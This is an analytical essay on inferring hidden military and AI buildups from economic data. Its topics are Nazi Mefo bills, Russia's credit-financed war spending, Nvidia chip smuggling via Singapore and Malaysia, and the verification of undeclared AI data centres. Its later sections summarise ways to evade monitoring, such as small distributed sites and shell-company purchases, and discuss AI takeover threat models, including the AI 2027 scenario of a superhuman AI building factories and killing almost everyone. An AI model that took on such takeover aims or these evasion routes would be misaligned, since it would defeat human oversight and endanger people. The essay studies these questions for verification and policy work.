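Even when the cargoes for a buildup are too small for ship trackers to detect, the government still has to pay its suppliers. The Soviet Union hid most of its arms spending under other headings in the budget, while Nazi Germany kept much of its spending out of the budget by paying arms makers through a shell company. Craig Kennedy, a former investment banker who studies the Russian economy at Harvard's Davis Center, argues in *Russia's Hidden War Debt (full report)* (2025) that Russia has done something similar with bank loans since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

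### How Mefo bills worked

The Treaty of Versailles restricted German rearmament, and German law limited how much credit the Reichsbank, the central bank, could create. Hjalmar Schacht, who became its president in 1933, evaded both restrictions through a company named Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Metallurgical Research Society), or Mefo. Haas, Reimer and colleagues describe it as a letterbox company founded by five large German firms and run by Reichsbank and military staff. GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, dates its founding to April 1933.

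The scheme used bills of exchange, an ordinary form of trade credit. A seller who has delivered goods writes a bill ordering the buyer to pay on a later date, and the buyer accepts the debt by signing it. If the seller wants cash sooner, a bank will buy the bill for slightly less than its face value, which is called discounting. The bank can then sell the bill to the central bank.

Suppose an arms maker delivered guns worth 1 million marks. It wrote a three-month bill for that amount, addressed to Mefo instead of the war ministry, and Mefo accepted it. The arms maker could then sell the bill to any German bank, for 990,000 marks at an interest rate of 4% a year. The bank could keep the bill as an investment or sell it to the Reichsbank, which paid with newly created money. Mefo had no income to pay its debts, but the government guaranteed the bills and could have them renewed when they fell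 due.

According to the account that the Nuremberg tribunal heard on 23 November 1945, reproduced on the history website PHDN, Germany's Mefo bills stayed secret because neither the Reichsbank's published statements nor the budget figures included them. By 1 April 1938, when the system ended, Mefo had accepted 12 billion marks of bills on a capital of 1 million marks. According to GHDI, the bills paid for about half of Germany's weapons purchases between 1934 and 1936, so an analyst who counted only the other payments would have missed about half of the spending.

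Contractors and bankers all over Germany handled Mefo bills, so many people must have known that Mefo existed, but very few could have known the bills' total value.

### What outsiders could see in the 1930s

German coal output grew by about 12% a year from 1933 to 1939, nearly doubling, which Collins interprets as a sign of preparation for war. Part of the growth was recovery from the Depression, but the United States was also recovering, and its coal output grew much more slowly.

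Even so, the size of the increase alone would not have revealed Germany's intentions at the time. Collins found only three other energy expansions of comparable importance in the past century: Saudi oil from 1965 to 1973, American shale in the 2010s, and Chinese coal after the pandemic. The Saudis and the shale companies wanted to sell fuel, and Collins is trying to determine whether China is preparing for war.

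Import figures were also ambiguous. Schacht became economics minister in August 1934 and put foreign trade under almost complete state control to limit imports to food and raw materials. Germany was preparing for war, but it was also short of foreign currency and trying to put its factories back to work, and either situation would have led it to favor ore over consumer goods.

In 1935 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told Parliament that Germany was spending more than £800 million (nearly 10 billion marks at the official exchange rate) that year on direct and indirect military preparations. Some of his figures on German finance came from Sir Henry Strakosch, a banker who chaired *The Economist*. Historians' estimates of that year's military spending are nearer 6 billion marks, although Churchill's definition was probably broader. He was right that the buildup was very large, ten years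 before the tribunal heard how Germany had paid for it.

Britain also had a government office, the Industrial Intelligence Centre, that studied the capacity of foreign industries to make arms. It was founded in 1931 under Major Desmond Morton. The Centre worked mainly from evidence about factories, raw materials and trade, so Germany's hidden credit did not seriously hinder it. In the mid-1930s it recognised that Germany was organising its industry for war.

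The Centre's main error was to believe by 1939 that the German economy was already close to its limit, and so dependent on imported materials that a blockade would seriously damage it. But Germany obtained oil, grain and metals from the Soviet Union after their pact of August 1939, and later took what it needed from occupied countries. Collins reports that coal deliveries to German consumers rose by about a third, from 189 million tonnes in 1938/39 to 250 million in 1942/43. Historians still disagree about how much of Germany's wartime growth came from slack in the pre-war economy and how much from conquest. The CIA made a similar mistake about Soviet oil in 1977.

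### Russia's first credit scheme

Russia used company debt to pay for weapons long before 2022. The rearmament programme that Vladimir Putin launched in 2007 was running out of money by 2010. A new ten-year plan scheduled 69% of its spending for 2016–20, but arms makers needed cash immediately, so at the end of 2010 the government began to guarantee bank loans to them.

The scheme was not classified, and Julian Cooper, a specialist in the Russian defence industry, soon noticed its effect. In a 2013 report that Kennedy quotes, he wrote that actual military expenditure was now "larger than shown by the budget alone".

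The scale of the borrowing became clear when the loans fell due. By 2016 the arms makers owed about 1.2 trillion roubles, and roughly two thirds of that appears to have gone bad. The state repaid the banks, and the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, explained the expense to parliament by saying that the loans had allowed the industry to rearm the country "within the allocations provided in the budget". By the end of 2019 the industry's debt had grown to 2.7 trillion roubles, and the state had to arrange another rescue.

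Some Russian banks became reluctant to lend more. In December 2021 the government proposed an amendment to the law on defence procurement, and Putin signed it on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion began. It requires the banks authorised to handle defence contracts to lend to contractors and subcontractors on preferential terms set by the government, which can decide the size of a loan, when it must be repaid and how creditworthy the borrower has to be.

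### Kennedy's calculation

Russian corporate debt grew slowly until the middle of 2022, then rose by 36.6 trillion roubles ($446 billion), or 71%, between July 2022 and November 2024. This increase was 1.9 times the defence budget for the same period and seven times what the state borrowed.

Russia's central bank tried to slow the growth by raising its key interest rate from 7.5% in July 2023 to 21% in October 2024. It found that companies borrowing on market terms had reduced their borrowing, while those with preferential loans kept borrowing. Its officials linked the preferential borrowers to state contracts but did not say what the contracts were for.

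To estimate how much of the new debt was paying for the war, Kennedy used the central bank's figures on rouble loans to 78 industries. Four of them (chemicals, finished metal products, electronics, and transport equipment other than cars) are the usual proxies for Russian arms manufacturing. He added eleven others whose work the army needed and whose debt rose by more than $300 million and more than 3.5% from August to October 2024, when interest rates were driving ordinary borrowers away. These included construction, wholesale trade, metals, oil refining, land transport and computer services. From mid-2022 the debt of the fifteen industries grew 2.7 times as fast as that of the other 63.

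His estimate is

war lending = new loans to the four arms industries + *s* × new loans to the other eleven,

where *s* is the share of the eleven industries' new borrowing that paid for the war. Kennedy sets *s* at 50% for his low estimate and 100% for his high one, which gives 72% and 118% of the defence budget. The difference between the two results is half of the eleven industries' new borrowing, so all of it must equal 92% of the defence budget, and the arms industries' borrowing only 26%. The table below uses these figures to show what other values of *s* would imply.

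| Share of the eleven industries' borrowing assumed to be for the war | War lending as a share of the defence budget | Trillion roubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 5 |
| 25% | 49% | 9 |
| 50% (Kennedy's low estimate) | 72% | 14 |
| 100% (Kennedy's high estimate) | 118% | 23 |

Kennedy calls 50% a conservative assumption because the eleven industries' debt grew almost as fast as the arms makers' (116% against 136%) and kept growing when interest rates were highest. But he chose the eleven partly because they were borrowing heavily in late 2024, so the growth of their debt is not independent evidence for the assumption. Eight other industries, including food production, fisheries, and oil and gas extraction, passed the same borrowing tests, but he left them out because their work seemed unrelated to the war. He therefore reduced the 23 industries identified from the loan data alone to fifteen,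 using his own judgement about what an army buys.

At the midpoint of Kennedy's range, putting the loans on the budget would have roughly doubled defence spending and raised the budget deficit from under 2% of GDP to 5.5% in 2023 and 6.2% in 2024. He thinks Russia could probably have borrowed the money openly but wanted its finances to look sustainable, to strengthen its position in any negotiations.

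### Objections

Kolyandr and Prokopenko replied in *No, Russia is not on the verge of a banking crisis* within days of Kennedy's first summary in January 2025. Citing central bank figures, they put the increase in corporate loans since 2022 at no more than $300 billion. They attributed about two thirds of that increase to companies replacing foreign-currency debt with rouble debt after the invasion.

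Refinancing probably explains less than that. According to *Strong growth in Russian bank lending continued last year* (2025), published by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, Russian companies' foreign debt fell by about $122 billion between mid-2022 and the end of 2024. They repaid some of this debt with their own cash. Even if they had replaced all of it with domestic loans, those loans would account for only about a quarter of Kennedy's $446 billion.

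However, the objection applies more strongly to his breakdown by industry, because it covers only rouble loans. Foreign-currency loans fell from 30% to 14% of Russian banks' corporate lending over three years, partly because borrowers converted them into roubles. A converted loan looks like new borrowing in the rouble figures. Metals and oil refining, two of Kennedy's eleven industries, are export businesses that often borrowed in foreign currency before the war.

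BOFIT also estimated that the industries directly supporting the war held a little under 10% of all corporate loans, or about 8.5 trillion roubles. Kennedy's figures for the four arms industries, 5 trillion roubles in new loans and debt growth of 136%, imply a similar total of about 8.7 trillion by the end of the period. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about the other eleven industries.

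Construction lending is hard to classify as civilian or military because loans for flats and loans for bunkers could be recorded in the same category. Kolyandr and Prokopenko say that most of the subsidised loans went to property developers under a mortgage scheme that ended in July 2024. Kennedy accepts that a housing boom explains some of the borrowing, but he also cites the defence minister's account of the fortifications in occupied Ukraine, which include 2,000 kilometres of anti-tank ditches and 45,000 bunkers. Civilian engineering firms helped to build them.

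Kolyandr and Prokopenko further argue that adding the loans to official spending is wrong because the budget already includes the credit subsidies. The budget does include the interest subsidy. If a contractor borrows 1 billion roubles at 5% when the market rate is 21%, the state pays the bank the missing 160 million a year from the budget. But the 1 billion principal passes through the budget only if the contractor defaults and the state steps in.

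A better argument is that Kennedy counted some spending twice. Contractors often borrow to cover their costs until the state pays them, so an analyst who adds the loan to the eventual payment counts the same weapons twice. The central bank's reports show this pattern. According to the Bank of Russia's *Банковский сектор* (2025), rouble loans to companies shrank by 0.5% in the first quarter of 2025, mainly because the state had spent heavily on its contracts in January and February. The bank's *О развитии банковского сектора Российской Федерации в декабре 2025* (2026) gives the same reason for a slowdown that December, and describes it as normal for the end of the year. Kennedy's data stop in November, just before these payments arrive, so they probably measure contractors' debts near their yearly peak.

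The effect seems too small to overturn his estimate, though. A fall of 0.5% is about 0.4 trillion roubles, compared with 14 trillion in his low case. The episode also supports part of his argument by showing that state contractors were borrowing enough to move the national total.

Finally, Kolyandr and Prokopenko doubted that the war could be taking 16% of GDP, because such a burden would have visibly reduced civilian production. Kennedy's own figures for the loans and the defence budget together come to about 8–10% of Russia's 2023 GDP for each year of the period.

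Russian officials have mostly defended the country's finances as sound instead of discussing the size of the war loans. Siluanov said in September 2023 that "everything necessary for victory is in the budget", seven years after he explained the earlier loans to parliament. In a 2026 review, the Bank of Russia described the financial sector as highly resilient and corporate credit risks as "not critical".

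### The estimate in 2026

SITE (2025), a research institute in Stockholm, adopted Kennedy's analysis in its spring report on the Russian economy, and journalists still use his figures. The Moscow Times' *Russian ‘Military Bank’ Posts 2025 Loss Amid Rising Defaults* (2026) reports that analysts think arms makers may have received more than 20 trillion roubles in loans, on top of 42 trillion in official funding. The loans would be about half the official funding, whereas in late 2024 Kennedy's midpoint for loans almost equalled official funding. The two comparisons may not cover the same things, but budget spending seems to have grown much faster than war lending since then.

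Official spending figures are consistent with this. Kluge's *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin's budget plans* (2026) reports that military spending in the first half of 2026 was 10.7 trillion roubles, 30% higher than a year earlier. By the end of July the budget deficit had reached 2.8% of GDP, almost twice the target for the whole year. The Moscow Times' *Russia Turns to State Banks to Help Finance Mounting Wartime Budget Deficit* (2026) reports that the finance ministry was preparing to borrow from state-controlled banks because it was struggling to sell bonds on the open market. If Kennedy is right, the banks that had been lending to the state's suppliers were about to lend to the state itself, and this debt would be visible.

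Banks have also suffered losses of the kind that Kennedy warned about. Promsvyazbank, which the government developed as the main bank for the arms industry, lost 19.2 billion roubles in 2025 after a 65.3 billion profit in 2024. It set aside nearly 300 billion roubles for bad loans, about three times the 2024 amount. But interest rates above 20% would have hurt ordinary borrowers too, so the losses do not show how much of the debt came from the war. Re: Russia's *A Cat in the Bank*, published in April, found that bad assets had passed 10% of the banking system's total, a common threshold for a crisis, without serious consequences so far.

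Euromaidan Press' *Half of Russia's budget now goes to war* reports that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, estimates Russia's 2025 military spending at about €250 billion, 66% more than Russia admitted. By that estimate, about €100 billion was recorded under civilian headings such as construction, computer systems and payments to soldiers' families. The BND's total can't be used to check Kennedy's, because the hidden items it includes are budget spending and his are bank loans. Unless the two overlap, the full cost of the war is higher than either total suggests.

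### When the evidence appeared

The table below compares the timing of the German scheme and the two Russian ones.

| | Mefo bills | Russia's first credit scheme | Russian war lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 1933 | End of 2010 | February 2022 |
| First public sign | By 1935, outside estimates of very high arms spending | December 2010, when parliament approved the guarantees | July 2022, when corporate debt began to surge |
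| Reading of its purpose | During the 1930s | 2013 | January 2025 |
| Reading of its size | November 1945 | October 2016 | January 2025, still disputed |

Kennedy's first summary appeared nearly three years after the Russian law. The central bank published the loan data throughout that period, and the government's newspaper had printed the amendment on 1 March 2022. Anyone who read it then could have learned that banks would have to finance the war, but not how much they would lend.

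The amount of hidden borrowing takes longer to estimate because credit booms look much the same at first, whatever their cause. If corporate debt normally grows by 10% a year and a hidden programme raises this to 20%, total debt after three months is only about 2% higher than it would have been, a gap that one large merger or a fall in the exchange rate could explain. After two years the gap is 19%. The analyst still has to separate the programme's borrowing from refinancing, housing and other borrowing, and Kennedy's critics disagree with him on this step.

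Evidence beyond the credit figures is needed to show what the borrowing was for. In Germany, outsiders inferred this from factories, raw materials and the government's open hostility to the Treaty of Versailles. For Russia, Kennedy relied on the 2022 law, the earlier loans and the date when borrowing began to rise sharply.

A default can reveal how much the state owes, as it did in 2016, when Siluanov had to ask parliament for the money. But that signal may come late. According to Kennedy, the Bank of Russia relaxed its monitoring of defence loans before 2022, so banks no longer have to report all the doubtful ones, and the regulator may not know how many have gone bad.

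## Chips, memory and the search for undeclared AI computing

Russian loan data showed signs of hidden war spending, and Nvidia's published accounts showed signs that AI chips were reaching China, long before anyone could measure either. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train advanced AI models. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but companies in Singapore and Malaysia could still buy them.

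### Sales billed to Singapore

Nvidia billed customers in Singapore $6.8 billion in the year to January 2024 and $23.7 billion the year after, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*. The second figure was 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2%. *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, by the pseudonymous analyst kakashiii111, reprints posts about these sales that go back to December 2023.

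Nvidia's explanation was that its customers centralise their invoices in Singapore and have the goods sent elsewhere, but its accounts did not show where. The analyst kakashiii111 tried to work out part of the answer for early 2025, when Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the rules on China. Singapore billing rose by $3 billion that quarter, about twice the usual increase, and kakashiii111 inferred that Chinese companies had bought at least $1 billion of H20s through subsidiaries there. But Nvidia billed $5.5 billion to China in the same quarter, enough to include every H20 it sold, so the only evidence for the inference is an unusual jump in a short series.

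Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue reached 22% in the quarter to July 2025. In the next quarter Nvidia began to sort its revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters, and Singapore no longer appeared in the table. Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, notes that in June Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials were investigating. An accounting professor told Rogelberg that one could not tell from public information whether the reporting change was connected to the end of those sales.

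### Customs records

Nvidia does not have to publish where its chips end up, but customs offices record shipments of the servers that contain them. Taiwan, where manufacturers assemble many of these servers, exported $3.4 million of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Its article *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* puts these exports at $6.45 billion for January to April 2025, more than in all of 2024.

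Malaysia was openly becoming a data-centre hub, and buyers were hurrying to beat new American export rules. The customs category includes laptops as well as AI servers. The size of the surge is also uncertain, since TrendForce, citing the same Taiwanese agency, gives $2.40 billion for March 2025.

In mirror statistics for 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Exporters have more reason than importers to hide this trade, because Malaysia has required permits for such exports since 2025, while selling the chips inside China is legal.

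In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers declared as electric components at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Servers that leave under a false label are missing from Malaysia's server exports but may still appear in China's imports, which could create a gap between the two countries' records. Goods in transit can cause a similar mismatch without any smuggling, and Epoch AI calls the data only "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

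Searching individual records finds far less. C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, about 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some records had no weight or insurance cost, or gave suspiciously round values, but a careful smuggler would avoid leaving such signs.

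### Estimating the number of smuggled chips

The residual method works better for chips than for mercury or oil because using a chip does not consume it. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia had located about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but some could have been in a warehouse or a building that Nvidia had not checked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

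Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. It made two estimates of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025 and combined them.

One Epoch AI estimate of the AI chips smuggled into China starts with public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine tenths of these come from two cases, Megaspeed and a group connected to the American server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then divides by its estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Its central guess for that share is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the smuggled total would be 250,000 at 80% detection and 2 million at 10%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI relied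 partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other estimate multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the chips each one sells. Following an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 resellers in 2024, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The number of resellers varies fourfold and the sales per reseller almost sixtyfold, so a better count of resellers would narrow the estimate only slightly. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, with a combined stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

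The table compares the results in H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence ranges in brackets. Of the earlier figures, those for 2024 are from CNAS and the rest are from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total to end of 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

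Epoch AI's central figure is about a third of China's AI computing, and its upper figure would be more than half. The three estimates agree partly because they share methods and sources. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about resellers. Epoch AI averages two component estimates, which gives it a narrower range than either component has. Averaging cancels errors only if they are unrelated, but both components rely on press investigations, sometimes of the same smugglers.

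In November 2026 The Information, a technology news site, alleged that a network including Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. That is more chips than Bloomberg had traced to Megaspeed in total, so the network would have needed other suppliers. Reuters could not verify the allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Culper Research, a short-seller that stands to gain if Nvidia's shares fall, claims that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026 (Quartz, 2026).

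Resale prices are better evidence of scarcity than of how many chips are being smuggled. Epoch AI found that restricted chips could sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, a broker sold chips that had cost about $50 million for more than $103 million. In another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. A premium shows that buyers cannot get enough chips legally, but the same premium could occur whether smuggled supply and demand are both small or both very large.

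### How long the estimates took

Reporters produced figures fastest when they could talk to sellers. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that resellers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in the previous three months, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. CNAS published its estimate for 2024 in June 2025, and Epoch AI published its estimate for 2024–25 in April 2026. The Malaysian mirror gap did not emerge until September 2026.

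Legal cases were slower. The Supermicro indictment alleges that $510 million of servers went to China in April and May 2025, but prosecutors did not unseal it until 19 March 2026, about ten months later (FDD, 2026). In November 2026 a rack of 72 Nvidia chips was found in a Shanghai data centre. Its manufacturer, Gigabyte, used the serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). A large AI training run takes a few months, so a developer with a larger cluster could have finished one before anyone checked the serial numbers.

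### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips that never enter China. Epoch AI leaves these out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed such rentals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and puts the total available to China at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Reuters obtained 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total (*Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). One records a $2.12 billion deposit from a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, for 615 computing systems. Another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. The 30 servers seized in Malaysia were worth about $0.4 million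 each, so Alibaba's subsidiary was probably paying for full racks rather than single servers.

The $13.3 billion does not measure chips delivered, because some entries overlap and some deals may never have gone through, according to IBTimes UK. The records also do not include the end users' names or evidence that hardware reached China. In this trade, the users are undeclared, though the buildings and machines may be fully visible.

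### A very large buyer of memory

AI processors also need large amounts of memory, and one very large buyer announced its plans. On 1 October 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed letters of intent with the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The companies set a target of 900,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs on which chips are made). That was roughly 40% of the world's capacity for DRAM, the working memory in computers. The letters were not binding, and a South Korean presidential adviser said the order was for 2029.

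Some memory prices had climbed steeply before the announcement. The contract price of 8-gigabit DDR4, an older type of chip, rose from $1.35 in March 2025 to $6.30 in September, according to the price tracker DRAMeXchange. This is poor evidence of a leak, because manufacturers had already said they were winding down DDR4 to make newer memory, much of it for AI. Share prices suggest that many investors did not know about the agreements. SK Hynix shares rose about 10% the day after the announcement and Samsung shares about 3.5%, which should not have happened if investors had already priced in the news.

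Newer memory then became much more expensive. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung was charging $239 for a 32-gigabyte module of DDR5, the current standard, up from $149 in September. Under the price rule, that 60% rise implies a buyer with 12% of the market if the combined elasticity is 0.2, or 36% if it is 0.6. Neither share can be right for OpenAI, which had barely begun to take deliveries. The agreements probably led other buyers to secure supplies early, as the Soviet grain purchases did in 1972, while every large AI company was also ordering more.

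Price data alone are therefore not enough to separate the effect of OpenAI's announcement from the general boom. An analyst who did not know about the agreements would have been even less able to work out who was buying. In September 2026 the world still had a memory shortage that could last until 2030, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026).

### Booms and sell-offs in the open

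Hidden demand for AI chips can be hard to detect because the market is growing so fast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the world's total grows at the same pace, it increases by 3% in about 12 days. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up 3% of world AI computing. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google-designed TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The increase alone was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the smuggled chips.

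Share prices are also volatile. Chip shares fell sharply in October and November 2026 in a sell-off unrelated to any secret project. An event study could subtract the sector-wide fall, but it would still have to account for news about particular companies. On 19 November the United States tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia, and Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. An analyst who saw a supplier's shares drop that week, or its exports to Malaysia stop, might have thought the supplier had lost a secret customer.

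### What a public census covers

Counting data centres directly requires no price data. Epoch AI also keeps a public census of the largest AI sites, and estimates their size from building permits, company statements and satellite photographs of their cooling equipment. When it launched the census in November 2025, it estimated that the sites held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

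The other 85% is mostly ordinary computing in smaller or less conspicuous buildings. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 17 million would lie outside the census. On Epoch AI's central estimate, chips smuggled into China would make up 4% of that remainder. Subtracting the computing at known sites from world chip sales therefore gives almost no information about secret sites. The census also cannot show who uses a site, which matters when companies rent out their machines.

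Coverage is worse in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's separate data on AI computing clusters, but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters because there was so little information. Outsiders can still learn a lot about a site once they know where it is. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

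### Finding a data centre that nobody has declared

Researchers have considered how governments could enforce a future agreement to limit AI development. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, five of which a country could use without the suspect's consent. Three of those five rely on economic data:

- Energy monitoring estimates how much computing a site could do from the electricity it receives.
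- Customs analysis looks for imports of chips that exceed the needs of a country's declared sites.
- Financial intelligence uses bank reports of large or unusual purchases of AI hardware.

Wasil and colleagues also consider whistleblowers and satellite or infrared images. They expect these methods to work for large facilities, but describe a way to evade each one. A builder could put the data centre inside a power plant, buy through shell companies, make chips domestically or use older ones. The paper's evidence comes mainly from other fields. For example, economists doubted China's growth figures because electricity use did not match them.

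The CIA's estimate of the power reaching the Soviet enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk is a closer precedent for energy monitoring, but the agency already knew where the plant was.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a secret AI project could use much smaller sites. They calculate that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes and 1/150 as much as the enrichment plant. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, enough in their example for a large training run. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and over 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, so a 6-megawatt site would not stand out. Chips were also becoming about 1.6 times more energy-efficient each year, so after three years the same computing would need about 1.5 megawatts.

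The argument depends on how well developers can split one training run between distant sites. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, though over its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart think a government hoping to break an agreement would accept a considerable extra cost, perhaps 30%, to split training between small sites. If splitting added much more than that to the cost, the project would need a few large data centres, and the methods in Wasil and colleagues' list would have a better chance of finding them.

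Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, since fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, servers around the world could verify each chip's location from how quickly it responds, though a thief who extracted the chip's secret cryptographic key could fake the response.

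The smuggling cases give some support to this approach. Bloomberg found a gap of 50,000 processors at Megaspeed by comparing its imports with its inventory, and Gigabyte identified the buyer of the Shanghai rack from its serial numbers. But those 50,000 chips would fill ten of Scher and Thiergart's small sites, and Gigabyte checked its numbers only after someone had found the rack. Preventing this would require tracking every chip continuously, and tracking could not cover chips made in a country that refused inspectors. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so that gap in coverage is small for now.

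Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both data centres and chips, but expect chips to be the more reliable target. Financial records can connect the two. Financing documents for the Shanghai rack linked it to a particular data centre, which the import figures and serial numbers did not. A government that paid for a secret data centre out of a classified budget would not need such financing.

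## How large a buildup must be before the signals appear

Scher and Thiergart's 6-megawatt data centres might hide the training of a powerful AI model, but an advanced AI system, or a small group using one, would still need factories, energy and materials to gain power or win a war. Some writers on AI risk expect this buildup to last long enough for others to respond. If the buildup were secret, unusual purchases might be the first warning.

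### The argument that factories take time

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep growing its own population after every human had died. Such AI would need mines, chip factories and power plants, and robots to run them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra argues that AI systems would probably need all this before they could drive humanity extinct, and thinks it more likely than not that they will have it within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years below 10%, and expects that going from a working prototype of a humanoid robot to 100 million or more cheap, durable ones would take 10 to 20 years.

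*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a much faster buildup. A superhuman AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives only one side the benefit of the new technology. He argues that if the strongest AI could build factories that quickly, the second strongest could fill buildings with air filters and disease sensors by the same date.

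Kokotajlo disagreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), arguing that defenders six months behind would probably lose because the stronger AI could sabotage their defences or find a strategy they had not considered. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied in the same discussion that physical infrastructure takes years to build, so a six-month delay seemed fine. His reply holds only if the defenders know early that they need defences. In *AI 2027* the factories are in plain sight, but political leaders trust the AI that runs them, so they would learn nothing new from economic data.

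Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to act even earlier. They propose that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Arnold (2025) replies in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, since a better algorithm can replace much of the hardware. A government might also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. A useful warning threshold therefore has to catch real projects and keep false alarms rare.

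### The threshold for prices

Suppose a hidden project's purchases grow each month by a share *s* of the world market. By the price rule, they push the price up by *s*/*ε* a month, where *ε* is the combined elasticity of supply and demand, so after *T* months the total effect is *sT*/*ε*. Ordinary news also moves the price, by a typical amount *σ* each month. If one month's movement does not predict the next, these movements partly cancel, and after *T* months they add up to about *σ*√*T*. The project's effect is twice as large as the noise when

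*sT* / *ε* = 2*σ*√*T*, and therefore *T* = (2*σε* / *s*)².

Suppose *s* = 1%, the elasticity is 0.3 and volatility is 6% a month, which is fairly normal for an industrial metal. The project then becomes detectable from the price after 3.6², or about 13, months, when it uses 13% of the market and has raised the price by about 43%. With *s* = 0.1%, detection would take about 1,300 months, or 108 years. By then the project would be using more than the whole original market, so in practice it could never be detected from the price.

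The table below changes one input at a time. Results above about 20% of the market are rough, because the price rule is accurate only for modest changes.

| Changed input | Months until the signal | Share of the market by then |
|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 1%, *ε* = 0.3, *σ* = 6%) | 13 | 13% |
| Growth of 2% of the market a month | 3 | 6% |
| Growth of 0.5% a month | 52 | 26% |
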